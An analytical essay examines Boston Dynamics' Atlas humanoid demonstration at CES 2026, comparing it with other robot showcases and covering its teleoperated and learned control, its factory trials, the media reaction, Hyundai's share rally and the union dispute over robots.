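A humanoid built on a Qualcomm computing platform collapsed at Computex 2026, a technology trade show in Taiwan. It was walking beside the presenter when it fell face down with a loud thud and couldn't get up. InternetUA's *Фіаско у прямому ефірі* (2026) reports that staff covered it with a cloth and carried it off. Qualcomm blamed a sudden communications failure. It said the robot had responded correctly by sinking to its knees to limit any harm, which sounds gentler than the fall the article describes.

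Losing the connection is a particular risk for a remotely piloted robot. At the DARPA finals, Atkeson's team lost contact with its Atlas for at least six minutes while the robot stood in front of the stairs. The pilot at CES was nearby, which probably reduced the risk, but the reports don't explain what the robot would have done if the link had failed.

The Qualcomm case also suggests that the record of live demonstrations is incomplete. Video of the collapse seems to have surfaced only around the end of July, well after the trade show, according to TechSpot's *Qualcomm's humanoid robot demo went hilariously wrong* (2026). Other failures may have attracted no attention.

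### The other robots at CES 2026

Several companies at CES had their robots try household tasks that were not part of the Atlas demonstration. LG's CLOiD, a robot with two arms and a wheeled base, took a towel from an LG executive and put it into a washing machine. It moved very slowly, and Ulanoff of TechRadar was impressed only because he had never seen CLOiD do so much.

SwitchBot's Onero H1, also on wheels, took a yellow garment from a couch, rolled to a washing machine, opened the door and put the garment in. Part of the garment was still hanging out, so the door wouldn't close. The robot didn't detect the problem or try to fix it. Ulanoff doesn't report who or what controlled either robot, or whether the companies told the audience.

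Atlas looked better than these robots partly because it didn't handle anything. Cloth is awkward to grasp because it changes shape, and laundry requires a robot to check its own results. Onero H1 performed each movement in the sequence but failed at the job, which a demonstration of walking and waving would not have revealed. The laundry robots had wheels, though, so they didn't have to balance on two legs. A robot from the Chinese company Fourier also had trouble handling objects. It beat Ulanoff at tic-tac-toe but couldn't fit the foam pieces into their slots, and he sometimes straightened them.

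The fighting and dancing robots' performances were closer to Atlas's. Small humanoids from EngineAI tumbled, danced and boxed, though Ulanoff never saw one land a punch. Unitree's humanoids also fought at the trade show, on 7 January. They probably still needed some human control, because the company's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in November 2026 that it had achieved fully autonomous fighting only in the previous month or two (Global Times, *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before*, 2026).

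Ulanoff noted that two well-known humanoids, Figure AI's Figure 03 and 1X's Neo, were not at the show, and that Optimus appeared only briefly. Elsewhere in the Mandalay Bay resort, where Hyundai had held its event, Scientific American's reporter watched a humanoid twitch through a preprogrammed wave.

### Was Atlas's walk exceptional by 2026?

Six weeks after the stage demonstration, dozens of Unitree humanoids performed kung fu with children at the Spring Festival Gala, a Chinese television show. Xinhua's *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026) reports that the gala aired live on 16 February. The robots did backflips, handled swords and nunchucks, and changed formation at up to 3 metres per second. International Business Times' *China's Humanoid Robots Steal Spotlight with Dazzling Kung Fu Performance* (2026) reports that none of them faltered.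 Unitree's robots had looked stiff and clumsy at the previous year's gala.

Accounts of who controlled the robots seem to conflict. Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves* (2026) calls the performance "fully autonomous", while IDC's *Beyond the Performance* (2026), a market analyst's article, describes the robots as largely pre-programmed. Both descriptions fit the preparations described in CCTV's *Martial arts show at CMG Gala showcases China's cutting-edge robotic technologies* (2026). The team made a 3D model of the 600-square-metre stage more than a month before the first rehearsal and timed each movement to the hundredth of a second. During the show, the robots found their positions with laser scanners, and one button controlled the whole group. People had decided the robots' movements in advance, and software kept the robots balanced and in place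 as they performed.

The gala was in one respect a stricter test of the software than the Atlas show, because nobody could steer each of several dozen robots around trouble. It also involved more robots. If 24 robots had independent chances of failing, a clean performance by all of them would support a success rate of at least 88% per robot, compared with 5% after a clean run by one robot. Their chances weren't really independent, because the robots shared a stage and much of their software. The state broadcaster produced the gala, and its directors could have cut away from a stumble.

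Races are better evidence because a robot has to keep going over a course set by the organisers. Only six of the 21 robots in Beijing's first humanoid half-marathon, in 2025, finished, and many fell over or had their heads come off, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A robot from the smartphone maker Honor won the 2026 race, on 19 April, in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record of about 57 minutes. It averaged about 25 kilometres per hour, compared with about 8 for the 2025 winner.

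In the Beijing half-marathon, Honor's winning robot navigated the course autonomously. A remotely controlled Honor robot finished about two minutes sooner, but the scoring favoured autonomy. The organisers said about 40% of the robots navigated on their own. The Associated Press reported that one robot fell at the start and another hit a barrier (*Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record*, 2026).

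A smooth walk across a flat stage was therefore not exceptional by the spring of 2026, and probably not in January either, because Unitree had been preparing its gala routine since November. Atlas did stand out for being much heavier than Unitree's smaller humanoids and for its fully rotating joints, which let it move in ways the kung fu routine did not require.

Even the more athletic robots kept falling when their makers had them try riskier feats than Atlas performed on stage. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a weightlifting robot toppled forward onto the judges' table, Open Magazine's *It came for the gold, found the judges instead* (2026) reports. In October, Unitree released a video of its new H2-X kicking in a car door and doing a flip after jumping from a platform about 4 metres high. Soon afterwards the same model failed a side flip at a live event and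 lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

| Demonstration | Task | Control | Visible failures | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA finals, June 2015 | Eight disaster-response tasks | Shared between operators and software | Dozens of falls | Many teams later explained their errors |
| Optimus, October 2024 | Serving drinks, playing games | Staff controlled some functions; walking reportedly autonomous | None reported | Musk didn't mention the operators on the webcast |
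| Aidol, November 2025 | Walking, waving | Not reported | Fell over | Company blamed the lighting or a malfunction |
| Atlas, January 2026 | Getting up, walking, waving | Engineer piloted from nearby | None reported | Jackowski acknowledged the pilot; the press release did not |
| CLOiD, January 2026 | Putting a towel in a washing machine | Not reported | Very slow | Not reported |
| Onero H1, January 2026 | Loading a washing machine | Not reported | Couldn't close the door | Not reported |
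| Unitree gala show, February 2026 | Kung fu in a group | Prepared routine, one button | None reported | Company described its preparations |
| Beijing half-marathon, April 2026 | Running 21 kilometres | About 40% autonomous, the rest remote | One fall at the start, one collision | Organisers announced the share of autonomous robots |

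## What did the autonomous task at the exhibition booth add?

A person steered Atlas on stage, and no reporter saw the robot handle anything there. At Hyundai's stand the next day, a prototype Atlas picked up car parts and put them in a rack without anyone steering it. The task was less spectacular than the walk on stage but much closer to the job Hyundai wants the robot to do.

### Sorting roof mouldings

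Lee Seong-jin reported for the Korean outlet Aju News that Hyundai's stand covered 1,836 square metres of the Las Vegas Convention Center. The "Tech Lab" at its centre was made to look like a research laboratory, and visitors could watch Atlas and Spot at work there.

The Investor (2026) gives the fullest account of the task. Atlas lifted roof mouldings, the trim strips along a car's roof, one at a time and placed each in its own slot on a multi-tier rack. Boston Dynamics engineers had trained the policy over several days with data they had collected for this task. The article doesn't give the number of examples they recorded.

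Engineers wearing teleoperation equipment stood nearby, ready to take over if Atlas made a mistake. Aya Durbin, who was in charge of choosing uses for the humanoid at Boston Dynamics, said any corrections would become training data. "This is not just a demo — it's a live experiment," she said. That is fair in that the engineers expected to learn from mistakes the robot made in front of an audience. But an experiment normally produces results that other people can examine, and reports of this one don't include any.

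These engineers were only a backup, whereas WBUR describes an engineer piloting the robot on stage. Crowe reports that Boston Dynamics ran both autonomous and teleoperated demonstrations at the stand that week, so visitors could easily have confused the two. A short clip of Atlas at the stand is therefore not enough to show that it was working on its own.

### How people teach Atlas a task

Until a few years ago, most robots ran on a chain of separate programs. Alberto Rodriguez, who directs the team responsible for Atlas's behavior, describes the chain in a Boston Dynamics webinar. One program found objects in the camera image and another placed them on a map. Others chose the next action, planned the movement and set the currents in the motors. These systems could do complex work, but they were hard to improve because a change to one program affected many others. Every new job also needed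 experienced engineers.

The 2024 video of the prototype moving engine covers seems to come from a stage in between. Boston Dynamics wrote in the video's description that a machine-learning model found the bins in the camera image, while the robot worked from a list of bins to move parts between.

With learning from demonstration, a single neural network replaces most of the chain. Boston Dynamics' accounts describe roughly this process:

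1. An operator does the task many times by teleoperation. The system records what the robot sensed and what the operator commanded.
2. People review the recordings, remove poor ones and label the rest.
3. The network learns to predict the operator's commands from the camera images and the robot's sense of its own position.
4. The team tests the resulting policy and decides which further examples to record.
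5. When the policy makes a mistake, an operator steps in and corrects it. The team adds the correction to the examples and trains the network again.

Rodriguez compares this to on-the-job training, since even an experienced new employee has to learn how things are done at a particular workplace. The engineers at the booth were ready to carry out the fifth step in public.

Corrections are valuable because they add examples of the kind of situation in which the network fails. A network trained only on smooth demonstrations has no example of what to do after a mistake. If a moulding slips a few centimetres in the robot's grip and that never happened in the recordings, the network may respond badly and put the robot in an even less familiar situation.

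At the company's headquarters, the *60 Minutes* crew watched a machine-learning scientist train Atlas to stack cups and tie a knot. The prototype has three fingers on each hand, one of which can swing round to act as a thumb. Touch sensors in the fingers help the network learn how hard to press. But Scott Kuindersma, the head of robotics research, told CBS News that it was still a challenge for an operator to precisely control both the movement and the force of the grippers.

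Lee reported that Atlas adjusted the strength of its grip in real time at the stand. It may well have done so, but there is reason for some caution because Boston Dynamics had listed force control with touch feedback among its future research topics less than five months earlier.

### The large behavior model of August 2025

The reports from the stand don't identify the network Atlas used. The best-documented candidate is the large behavior model that Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute (2025) presented on 20 August 2025. The policy at the stand also learned from data collected for the task, and people corrected it by teleoperation, so the engineers probably made it in a similar way, though it could have been a different model.

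The August model has 450 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to Boston Dynamics, it takes in images from the robot's head cameras, the positions of the robot's body parts and a written instruction. It produces a short plan with target positions for the hands, feet, torso, neck and fingers, and the balance controller carries out that plan.

Each plan has 48 steps and covers 1.6 seconds. Atlas usually carries out the first 24 steps, which take 0.8 seconds, before the network makes a new plan from fresh images. So if a part slips just after a plan begins, the network may be unable to respond for most of a second. That delay would be far too long for keeping a robot upright, but it is often short enough for picking up a part.

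If the hands, feet and torso each take six numbers for position and orientation, and the 14 finger joints and the neck take one each, every step of a plan has 45 numbers and the whole plan has 2,160. The network can't simply learn the average of what operators did, because if some reached round a post on the left and others on the right, the average path would run straight into the post.

Boston Dynamics trained the network with a method called flow matching, which avoids this problem. The company doesn't give its equations, but in the usual form, training takes a recorded plan *a* and an equally long list of random numbers *ε*, and mixes them:

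*x* = (1 − *s*)*ε* + *s a*, with *s* between 0 and 1.

The network receives the mixture *x*, the value of *s* and what the robot sensed at the time. It learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the random numbers to the recorded plan. When the robot is working, the computer starts with new random numbers and follows the predicted direction in small steps to reach a usable plan. The plan may go round the left or the right of the post, depending on the random start, but should rarely go through the middle.

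In the video released with the announcement, Atlas tidied a mock workshop full of Spot parts. It took legs from a cart, folded them and put them on a shelf. It then pulled out a bin on the bottom shelf and filled it with face plates, before turning round and emptying another bin by the handful. While Atlas worked, researchers shut the lid of a box and pushed the box across the floor, and the robot adjusted. Early versions of the policy couldn't cope with a closed lid or a dropped part. The team fixed this by recording examples of recovery and retraining the network, without changing the algorithm.

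The video is uncut, and one network controlled the whole sequence. A new written instruction started each of the three jobs, so Atlas didn't decide for itself what to do next. Toyota Research Institute stresses that most earlier humanoids used separate systems for the legs and the arms, while this model treats feet and hands almost alike. The institute's statement that the model has "direct control of the entire robot" slightly overstates its role, since the balance controller still operates between the model and the motors.

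TechTalks' *Why the boring new video of Boston Dynamics Atlas is a big deal* (2025) calls the video "very boring" compared with the stunts, but considers it more relevant to real uses because Atlas followed a learned policy instead of a rigid script.

The researchers also found they could often play the plans back at 1.5 to 2 times the operator's speed without making the policy much less successful. This matters for a factory because operating a robot through a headset tends to be slow. They trained the same kind of model on a test stand that consists only of Atlas's upper body, where it learned to tie a rope, spread a tablecloth and handle a 10-kilogram car tyre. Those tasks show the method's range, but they didn't require the robot to keep its balance.

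Boston Dynamics doesn't give a success rate for any of these tasks. It presumably has such figures, since it calls measuring whether one policy is better than another "the key ingredient" of steady progress. Toyota Research Institute's team had published detailed trial results for other robots that year.

### The trial in Georgia

Atlas had practised sorting parts in a real factory before CES. Hyundai Motor Group says the prototype completed pilot testing in October 2025 at its Metaplant, a car factory near Savannah, Georgia. The demonstrations at the stand included a repeat of that test.

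*60 Minutes* filmed Atlas at Hyundai's Georgia plant. The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026) describes workers watching as the robot practised sorting roof racks for the assembly line without human help. Jackowski told the programme that this was the first time Atlas had left the laboratory to do real work. The parts may have been the same at the plant and the booth, since "roof rack" and "roof moulding" could be two reporters' names for similar long strips, but this isn't clear from the articles.

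Accounts differ slightly on how independently the robot worked. The American Bazaar writes that Atlas sorted the racks autonomously, while heise online's *Atlas sorts car parts* says it worked "largely without human assistance" in the plant's parts warehouse, which allows for the possibility of some help. Hyundai says the prototype performed "fully autonomous actions", but doesn't publish a record of interventions that would support the stronger wording.

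It is also unclear whether any of the parts Atlas sorted went into cars. Hyundai calls the trial both a pilot test and a proof of concept, and the reports say Atlas "practiced". The plant already had more than 1,000 industrial robots and nearly 1,500 employees, so it could run without Atlas.

At the company's headquarters, the *60 Minutes* crew also saw Atlas fall while attempting a duck walk. Kuindersma said the team loves it when this happens because a fall often teaches them something about the system. Durbin had much the same attitude at CES. It makes sense in a laboratory, though falls would be less welcome in a factory.

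### How well did Atlas do?

Neither company appears to have published a success rate for the task at the stand, and the visitors' accounts don't give one either. The Investor praises the robot's precision and stability but doesn't report its speed, how many parts it placed or dropped, or whether the engineers ever had to step in. Lee describes "precision sorting" but gives no figures. In TechRadar, Lance Ulanoff writes one sentence about Atlas's factory work, although he describes in detail how other robots at the trade show failed.

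His silence might mean that nothing went wrong while he watched, but it is weak evidence because he doesn't say how long he watched or whether the demonstration he saw was autonomous.

Atlas would eventually have to match the 99.7% reliability that Rodriguez says factory lines reach today. He says he doesn't yet have a really good solution for getting robots to that level. He doesn't define the percentage, but he says a modern plant builds 1,000 cars a day. If the percentage means the share of parts handled correctly, such a plant would have three errors a day for a part that each car needs once, compared with 50 at 95% reliability.

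A visitor who saw Atlas place ten mouldings without an error could rule out success rates below about 74%, by the same reasoning that applies to repeated clean runs of a stage show. To support a rate of 99.7%, Atlas would need to make about 1,000 correct placements in a row, which would take a little over eight hours at an assumed 30 seconds per part. Boston Dynamics could have collected a useful count during the trade show, and may have done so privately.

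### Closer to factory work than a walk

The task at the stand is better evidence about factory use than the walk, even without a success rate, because it tested what the developers find difficult. In the webinar, Rodriguez says that keeping a legged robot from falling is now an easy problem and no longer a bottleneck. In the Association for Advancing Automation's *Aya Durbin on What It Will Actually Take to Deploy Atlas* (2026), Durbin says that manipulation is probably the hardest part of deploying humanoids. At the stand, Atlas had to find each moulding with its cameras, grip it, and line it up with a slot without a pilot controlling it.

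Parts sequencing in a real plant is much harder than what reporters saw. Jackowski said in a company article in early 2025 that suppliers deliver parts in containers that each hold one variant. A complete solution would have to handle thousands of different parts, some of them heavy, and recognise when picking, carrying or inserting one has gone wrong. Durbin adds problems such as empty containers and parts without barcodes.

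| What the job requires | What reporters described at the stand |
|---|---|
| Picking up a part and placing it in the right slot | Atlas did this |
| Handling many kinds of part | Roof mouldings are the only part they name |
| Following orders from the factory's computer system | Not reported |
| Reaching into dark, deep containers | Not reported; the mouldings' starting position is unclear |
| Dealing with missing stock or barcodes | Not reported |
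| Recovering from mistakes without help | Engineers stood ready; number of interventions unknown |
| Keeping pace with the assembly line | No speed given |

The engineers on standby matter most for the economics. Jackowski himself wrote that a robot that "requires frequent help from a person" isn't valuable. One engineer per robot is reasonable during training, but would cancel the labour savings if it continued. The important number is therefore how quickly interventions decline as corrections accumulate, and a single day at a trade show is too short to measure that.

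The demonstration doesn't support Boston Dynamics' claim that customers will be able to adapt the product Atlas to their own use in less than a day. The company's own engineers needed several days to train the prototype for one task at CES. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because the claim concerns a later robot with newer software.

By the autumn of 2026, Atlas was practising on a wider range of parts. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes a film that Boston Dynamics made with Hyundai and Bloomberg Media Studio at a new training centre in Georgia. In the film, Atlas lifts a wheel and tyre with both arms and works around a car with a second Atlas. Researchers stand next to the robot, checking monitors and watching every movement.

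## How did commentators read the demonstration?

Most reactions date from January 2026, and many commentators did not distinguish the piloted walk on stage from the autonomous sorting at Hyundai's stand. Independent roboticists appear to have said little about the stage demonstration, though some had commented on earlier Atlas robots or on humanoids in general. Technology journalists, stock analysts and Hyundai's labour union said much more.

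### High praise and a prize

Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar was among the most enthusiastic reporters who saw Atlas in person. He wrote that none of its skills looked like gimmicks or seemed built just for the day. He also thought Atlas had "a better sense of its surroundings" than most robots at CES, and that it might be the best humanoid of all.

The way Atlas got up supports his claim about gimmicks. The prototype stood up the same way in its first video, in April 2024, and the engineers had practical reasons for the movement. The full turns of the torso are also useful in a factory. But the waves and the arm swing towards the blue robot were only for the audience, and the company said the pilot was too.

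A piloted walk can't show that a robot senses its surroundings well, because the engineer steering it could see the stage. At Hyundai's stand, however, Atlas had to find each roof moulding with its cameras. Ulanoff mentions that it did factory work "in other demos", so he may have formed his opinion there, but he doesn't distinguish those demos from the walk. His claim that Atlas had more command of its skills than most of its rivals is better supported. Atlas got up and walked without a visible mistake, while some of the other robots he saw shuffled or fell over.

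Ulanoff also bet that Atlas would be the first home humanoid that doesn't disappoint. But Crowe quotes Robert Playter as calling homes the wrong place to start, because humanoids cost too much, can do too little and have no safety standards to meet. Playter looked forward to a robot that would help him out of bed "20 years from now".

On 9 January, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced that Atlas had won "Best Robot" in the trade show awards given by CNET Group, which consists of the technology publications CNET, PCMag, Mashable, ZDNET and Lifehacker. The prize is good evidence that Atlas impressed technology journalists, although Mashable's reporter had found the way it stood up awkward. The prize is much weaker evidence of how good the robot is, because judges for such awards compare a robot only with others on display, and two of the best-known competitors, Figure 03 and Neo, were absent. The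 judges also had no published failure rates to compare.

Some coverage was more sensational. Gulf News' *Robot party gets wild* (2026) called the demonstration "jaw-dropping" and announced an "epic humanoid dance-off" with Tesla and China. No such contest took place, and the dancers at Hyundai's event were mostly four-legged Spot robots. Below the headline, the article continues with the Associated Press's sober opening sentence, so its readers got the agency's reporting with a much more sensational framing.

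In a post that Futurism reproduced, X user Carlos E. Perez wrote that everybody else was "playing catch-up". Six weeks later, dozens of Unitree's humanoids did backflips on Chinese television, which made his claim hard to maintain, at least for athletic movement. A later profile on Boston Dynamics' *Media Coverage* page describes Atlas as leaving "the dance floor for the factory floor" in early 2026. This was premature, because the same sentence puts the first industrial deployments in the future.

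### The cautious reports

Crowe called the demonstration "low-key". He thought the robots drew the most attention but the partnership with Google DeepMind was more important, and argued that humanoids have to get beyond pre-programmed routines to do many different jobs. Playter made much the same point, saying that the remaining work is difficult to automate "because the tasks vary so much".

The stage demonstration fits this diagnosis, since a person steered Atlas and had probably prepared some of its movements. It was uncertain whether DeepMind would solve the problem. As of 5 January, the partnership had only been announced, and the most impressive things Atlas had learned came from older partnerships with Toyota Research Institute and the RAI Institute. Crowe said it was unclear what the new deal would mean for either of them.

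The Associated Press report on WBUR said Atlas's walk "appeared flawless", but that "many experts" expected human-like robots that can do many tasks to take a long time to become established in workplaces or homes. It added that humanoids didn't yet have enough dexterity to threaten many jobs. These assessments are compatible, because a robot can walk very well and still be clumsy with its hands.

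The agency didn't name the doubting experts, but Rodney Brooks had expressed similar doubts four months earlier, and nothing on stage contradicted him. The agency quoted only one outsider, Alex Panas, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey who had helped lead a robotics panel that day. He said the question was where the technology would be useful, and that some robots would look humanoid and others wouldn't. Futurism later reused the quotation in its article on Atlas, although Panas had been talking about robots in general.

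Two researchers had commented on earlier Atlas videos. Douglas Stephen, who had competed in the DARPA contest with the Florida institute IHMC, told Michigan Public (2017) that the hydraulic Atlas was incredibly impressive because Boston Dynamics had built the fluid channels into the robot's structure, which made it lighter and more compact than a machine full of hoses. In *"Behind the scenes" look at how Boston Dynamics taught Atlas*, the computer scientist Dave Touretzky (2023) called the robot's actions in the video with the bag of tools highly scripted and carefully practised, but thought it a significant advance that Atlas could perform them at all.

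Both men credited the company for what the machine could physically do, and Touretzky did so without assuming that it had decided anything for itself. By that standard, the company deserves credit for the robot's electric joints and for a successful demonstration in front of an audience. The walk was a smaller achievement, because robots named Atlas had been walking for more than ten years.

### "A remote-controlled toy"

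Slashdot readers were more critical. One wrote that the companies had demonstrated "a remote-controlled toy". Another remembered that Atlas had also been under remote control ten years earlier, and asked whether it had learned to open doors yet.

A third reader replied that the impressive part was the fluid movement and balance, "and that part is not remote control". This is almost certainly right, because human reactions are too slow to keep the robot balanced. But it is a modest defence, since even Boston Dynamics' Alberto Rodriguez now considers balance an easy problem.

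The commenter AmiMoJo wrote that a robot copying a person's movements is "just a party trick". But if the operator only gives commands such as "go over here", AmiMoJo argued, the robot does most of the task itself, and in a factory a computer could give the same commands. Atlas was probably closer to following commands than to copying a person.

But "party trick" is unfair to the second case, because Boston Dynamics also uses this kind of control to record examples that teach Atlas to work alone. Trainers were still teleoperating the robot at Hyundai's new training centre in Georgia in the autumn of 2026, according to IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026).

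Another reader compared the walk with the company's ten-year-old videos and found the movements equally fluid. The reader argued that the company had either faked the old videos or made no real progress since. But the videos showed the robots' best attempts, so a live walk that looks no better can still mean that the robot has become much more reliable. Nobody has published fall rates for both robots, so it is impossible to say how much more. The robot has also visibly improved at getting up, which the Atlas robots at the DARPA finals couldn't do after a fall.

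The complaint that Atlas handled nothing is more justified, because an older Atlas had already handled an object in front of an audience. IBTimes UK's *Watch Boston Dynamics' improved humanoid Atlas robot take a hilarious tumble* describes a 2017 presentation at which the hydraulic Atlas carried a box across the stage, after a human-controlled, four-legged SpotMini had pulled the box away from it. The crowd gave a standing ovation, but on its way out Atlas hit a light projector and fell off the stage and through the curtain. "I wish I could pretend it was supposed to do that," Marc Raibert said. After that fall, the company may have been glad to keep the Las Vegas routine simple.

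One Slashdot reader didn't care whether a robot could walk, and wanted one that could go to the fridge, choose the right kind of beer, rinse a glass and pour the beer without a head. In Boston Dynamics' refrigerator video four months later, a researcher still had to take out the drink.

### Did Atlas do a backflip at CES?

Slashdot readers complained that Atlas had done too little, but several news sites credited it with a stunt that nobody reported from the ballroom. The sites were describing a short clip in which Atlas jumps backwards from a standing position and lands on its feet, then staggers and flails its arms to stay upright, and part of one hand flies off.

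The earliest trace of the clip is a 10 January post on X by Sawyer Merritt, who mostly comments on Tesla and electric cars. According to Blockchain.News' *Boston Dynamics Unveils Atlas Humanoid Robot Performing Backflip at CES 2026* (2026), Merritt wrote that Boston Dynamics had released a new video at CES. The same article then describes the video as a live event, with a "flawless" backflip "captivating audiences". The robot lost part of its hand on landing, so the article is wrong about the backflip and a poor guide to the rest as well.

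Two days later, Notebookcheck's *Boston Dynamics Atlas humanoid robot does backflip to lose hand* described a publicity stunt "during Boston Dynamics' CES presence", which could mean at the trade show or just in the same week. The headline says the robot lost its hand, but according to the article it lost the cap of its hand.

Ngo (2026), in *US's Boston Dynamics humanoid robot performs backflip, loses hand*, repeated the story on 14 January for the Vietnamese news site VnExpress and cited Notebookcheck. This version removes the ambiguity by placing the backflip "in a demonstration at CES 2026" and the head and torso turns in "another on-stage demonstration". It also says Atlas lost its whole hand rather than the cap.

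In February, Sebayang added that this had been Atlas's first attempt at a backflip. That is wrong if it refers to the prototype, which had landed one in a Santa suit in December 2024. It might be true of the product version, and Notebookcheck says the robot in the clip has the product's 56 degrees of freedom. But the writer could have taken that number from the launch announcement without checking which robot was jumping.

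A live backflip is unlikely. None of the four detailed reports from the ballroom mentions one, and neither does Boston Dynamics' press release in its description of the live show. The press release is weak evidence, because the company probably wrote it beforehand. Ulanoff's omission is stronger evidence, because he described other robots' mishaps at the show with some relish and would have had good reason to mention Atlas losing parts in front of a crowd.

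The clip was therefore probably a video that came out during the trade show, as Merritt's post suggests. Merritt may not have been the first to post it, and it is unclear where the robot jumped, who filmed it, or whether Boston Dynamics meant to publish the clip.

A second video was also confused with the live demonstration. Barrientos's *Watch Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Do A Full Back Flip With Cartwheel* describes a perfect "gymnastics routine at CES 2026". This is almost certainly the video of a cartwheel and backflip that Boston Dynamics released in February, a month after the show. People who know the demonstration only from such articles could easily believe that Atlas performed acrobatics live in Las Vegas.

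### An owl or *The Exorcist*

Atlas's head turn reminded the Associated Press of an owl and Tangermann of the possessed girl in the horror film *The Exorcist*. He called the robot's way of moving "skin-crawlingly unnatural" and pointed out that "demonstration" contains the word "demon". He didn't think Atlas moved badly, and wrote that it strutted confidently to the front of the stage, but it bothered him that the spinning joints dispelled any illusion of a human being.

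Opinions differed on how human the robot should look. Alan Flett, who commented under Crowe's article, complained that the blue product version looked much less human than Tesla's Optimus and asked Boston Dynamics to make it more like Optimus. The company had deliberately chosen a less human look.

Such reactions are a matter of taste and don't show how mature the machine is. But they could matter to Hyundai if its employees dislike working next to a robot that turns its torso back to front, and nobody seems to have asked the workers in Georgia whether they would.

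Tangermann also wasn't convinced that two legs are the best choice for factory work, and he mentioned warnings that humanoids could become the next financial bubble.

### Why did Hyundai's shares rise?

Investors weren't worried about a bubble that month. Hyundai Motor's shares rose 85% in three weeks, from about 296,500 won at the end of 2025, according to fnnews (2026), to 549,000 won at the close on 21 January. Claims Journal's *Hyundai Motor Value Leaps Past GM's as Atlas Fuels Robot Fever* (2026) reports that the rise made the company worth $76.4 billion, more than General Motors, and dates the start of the rally to the unveiling of the new Atlas.

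The timing of the rise in Hyundai Motor's shares gives some reason to doubt that a few minutes of walking added billions to the company's market value. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Hyundai Motor shares rise 15% to hit record high*, reported for Reuters that the shares rose by up to 14.9% on 7 January. The presentation had begun at 6 a.m. on 6 January in Seoul, three hours before the stock exchange opened, so investors had already had a whole trading day to react to it.

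Shin Yoon-chul, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, told the agency that the plans for Atlas couldn't fully explain the jump. He noted that the companies had shown the product version only as a static mock-up. Investors also seemed to hope for a closer alliance with the chipmaker Nvidia, because Hyundai's chair, Chung Euisun, had met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at the show. The one-day delay fits this explanation, but it would also fit a reaction to the autonomous sorting at Hyundai's stand, which took place while it was night in Seoul.

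The size of the rally also suggests that investors were counting on more than Boston Dynamics, probably cheaper car production or the Nvidia alliance. Hyundai Motor's market value rose 85% to $76.4 billion, a gain of about $35 billion. In July, securities firms valued all of Boston Dynamics at no more than about $67 billion. Even at that price, the 56.3% stake that Hyundai Motor shares with Kia and Hyundai Mobis would be worth about $38 billion, split among the three companies.

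The analysts' own arguments were mostly about Hyundai as a manufacturer rather than how well the prototype walked. In The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor shares rally on humanoid robot prowess* (2026), Yoo Ji-woong of Daol Investment & Securities expected humanoids to lower production costs and thought only Hyundai and Tesla could introduce them at their own car plants within three years. Park Kwang-rae of Shinhan Investment & Securities pointed to the group's stable cash flow. The article also mentions that Hyundai had hired Milan Kovac, the former head of Tesla's humanoid programme, as an adviser.

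Press coverage may have added to the enthusiasm. When the shares rose by another 8% on 19 January, unnamed industry sources credited favourable foreign reports about Atlas, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Feature Stock] Hyundai Motor Surges Over 8% on Robot Momentum* (2026). The first report the newspaper cited, from the Associated Press, was already two weeks old. The newspaper repeated the agency's description of robots that can work in place of people but left out the experts' doubts.

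Hyundai's shares reached 590,000 won on 22 January before investors began to take profits. A Slashdot reader had predicted that two recent battery announcements would do more for the company than "this cool tech", but that was badly wrong, at least for that month's share price.

### "Not a single robot"

Hyundai's Korean union responded on the same day as the peak. Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026) reports that the union warned of "employment shocks" in an internal letter seen by the news agency, and declared that "not a single robot" would enter the workplace without its agreement. The union accused the company of using robots to cut the workforce and also objected to the shift of car production to Georgia.

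The union's economic argument was that a company has to keep paying its workers, while a robot costs little once the company has it. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026) gives an estimate of up to 14 million won ($9,500) a year for maintaining a humanoid such as Atlas. That estimate excludes the wages of anyone who has to help the robot and the purchase price, which TechRadar guessed would be at least twice the $75,000 that a Spot costs. Hyundai replied that the robots would mainly do repetitive and dangerous work that people avoid.

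The union's response doesn't necessarily show that it thought more highly of Atlas than the Associated Press did, because the two were considering different periods. The agency was writing about what humanoids could do in January 2026, while the union was bargaining over factories from 2028 onwards and had to take the company's plan seriously whether or not the robot was ready. The Korea JoongAng Daily joked in a headline that Atlas couldn't "even cross Hyundai's plant", although the prototype had already practised at the plant in Georgia.

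The dispute grew during the year's wage negotiations. In June, Lee Min-hyung's *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (2026) reported that the union was ready to strike for job protection. Partial strikes followed in July. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (BHRRC, 2026), a human rights organisation's summary of Korean coverage, describes them as the car industry's first stoppage over humanoids.

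That description is too simple, because the union was also fighting over money. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) lists base pay, bonuses, a later retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers as the points of disagreement, and does not mention robots. But Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) lists the new technology among the key obstacles. Robots were probably one of several causes.

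In late August, 61.55% of the union members who voted accepted a deal. Hyundai promised to keep the union informed about new technologies and to hire 500 technical workers in Korea, 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. Neither account of the deal includes the veto over robots that the union had demanded in January.

The union at Kia, Hyundai's sister company, has since asked for a special body to protect workers' interests as AI spreads, IT之家 reports. Hyundai's vice chair, Chang Jae-hoon, has answered such fears by saying the company will still need people to operate, train and maintain the robots. He is surely right that it will need some, but it will need fewer as Atlas becomes more reliable.

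## What was promised on stage, and how much of it has happened?

Investors and the union were reacting to a timetable that Hyundai and Boston Dynamics set out in the presentation and in press releases on the same day. By early December 2026 the companies had kept the easiest promises, but the dates for the hardest were still one to four years away.

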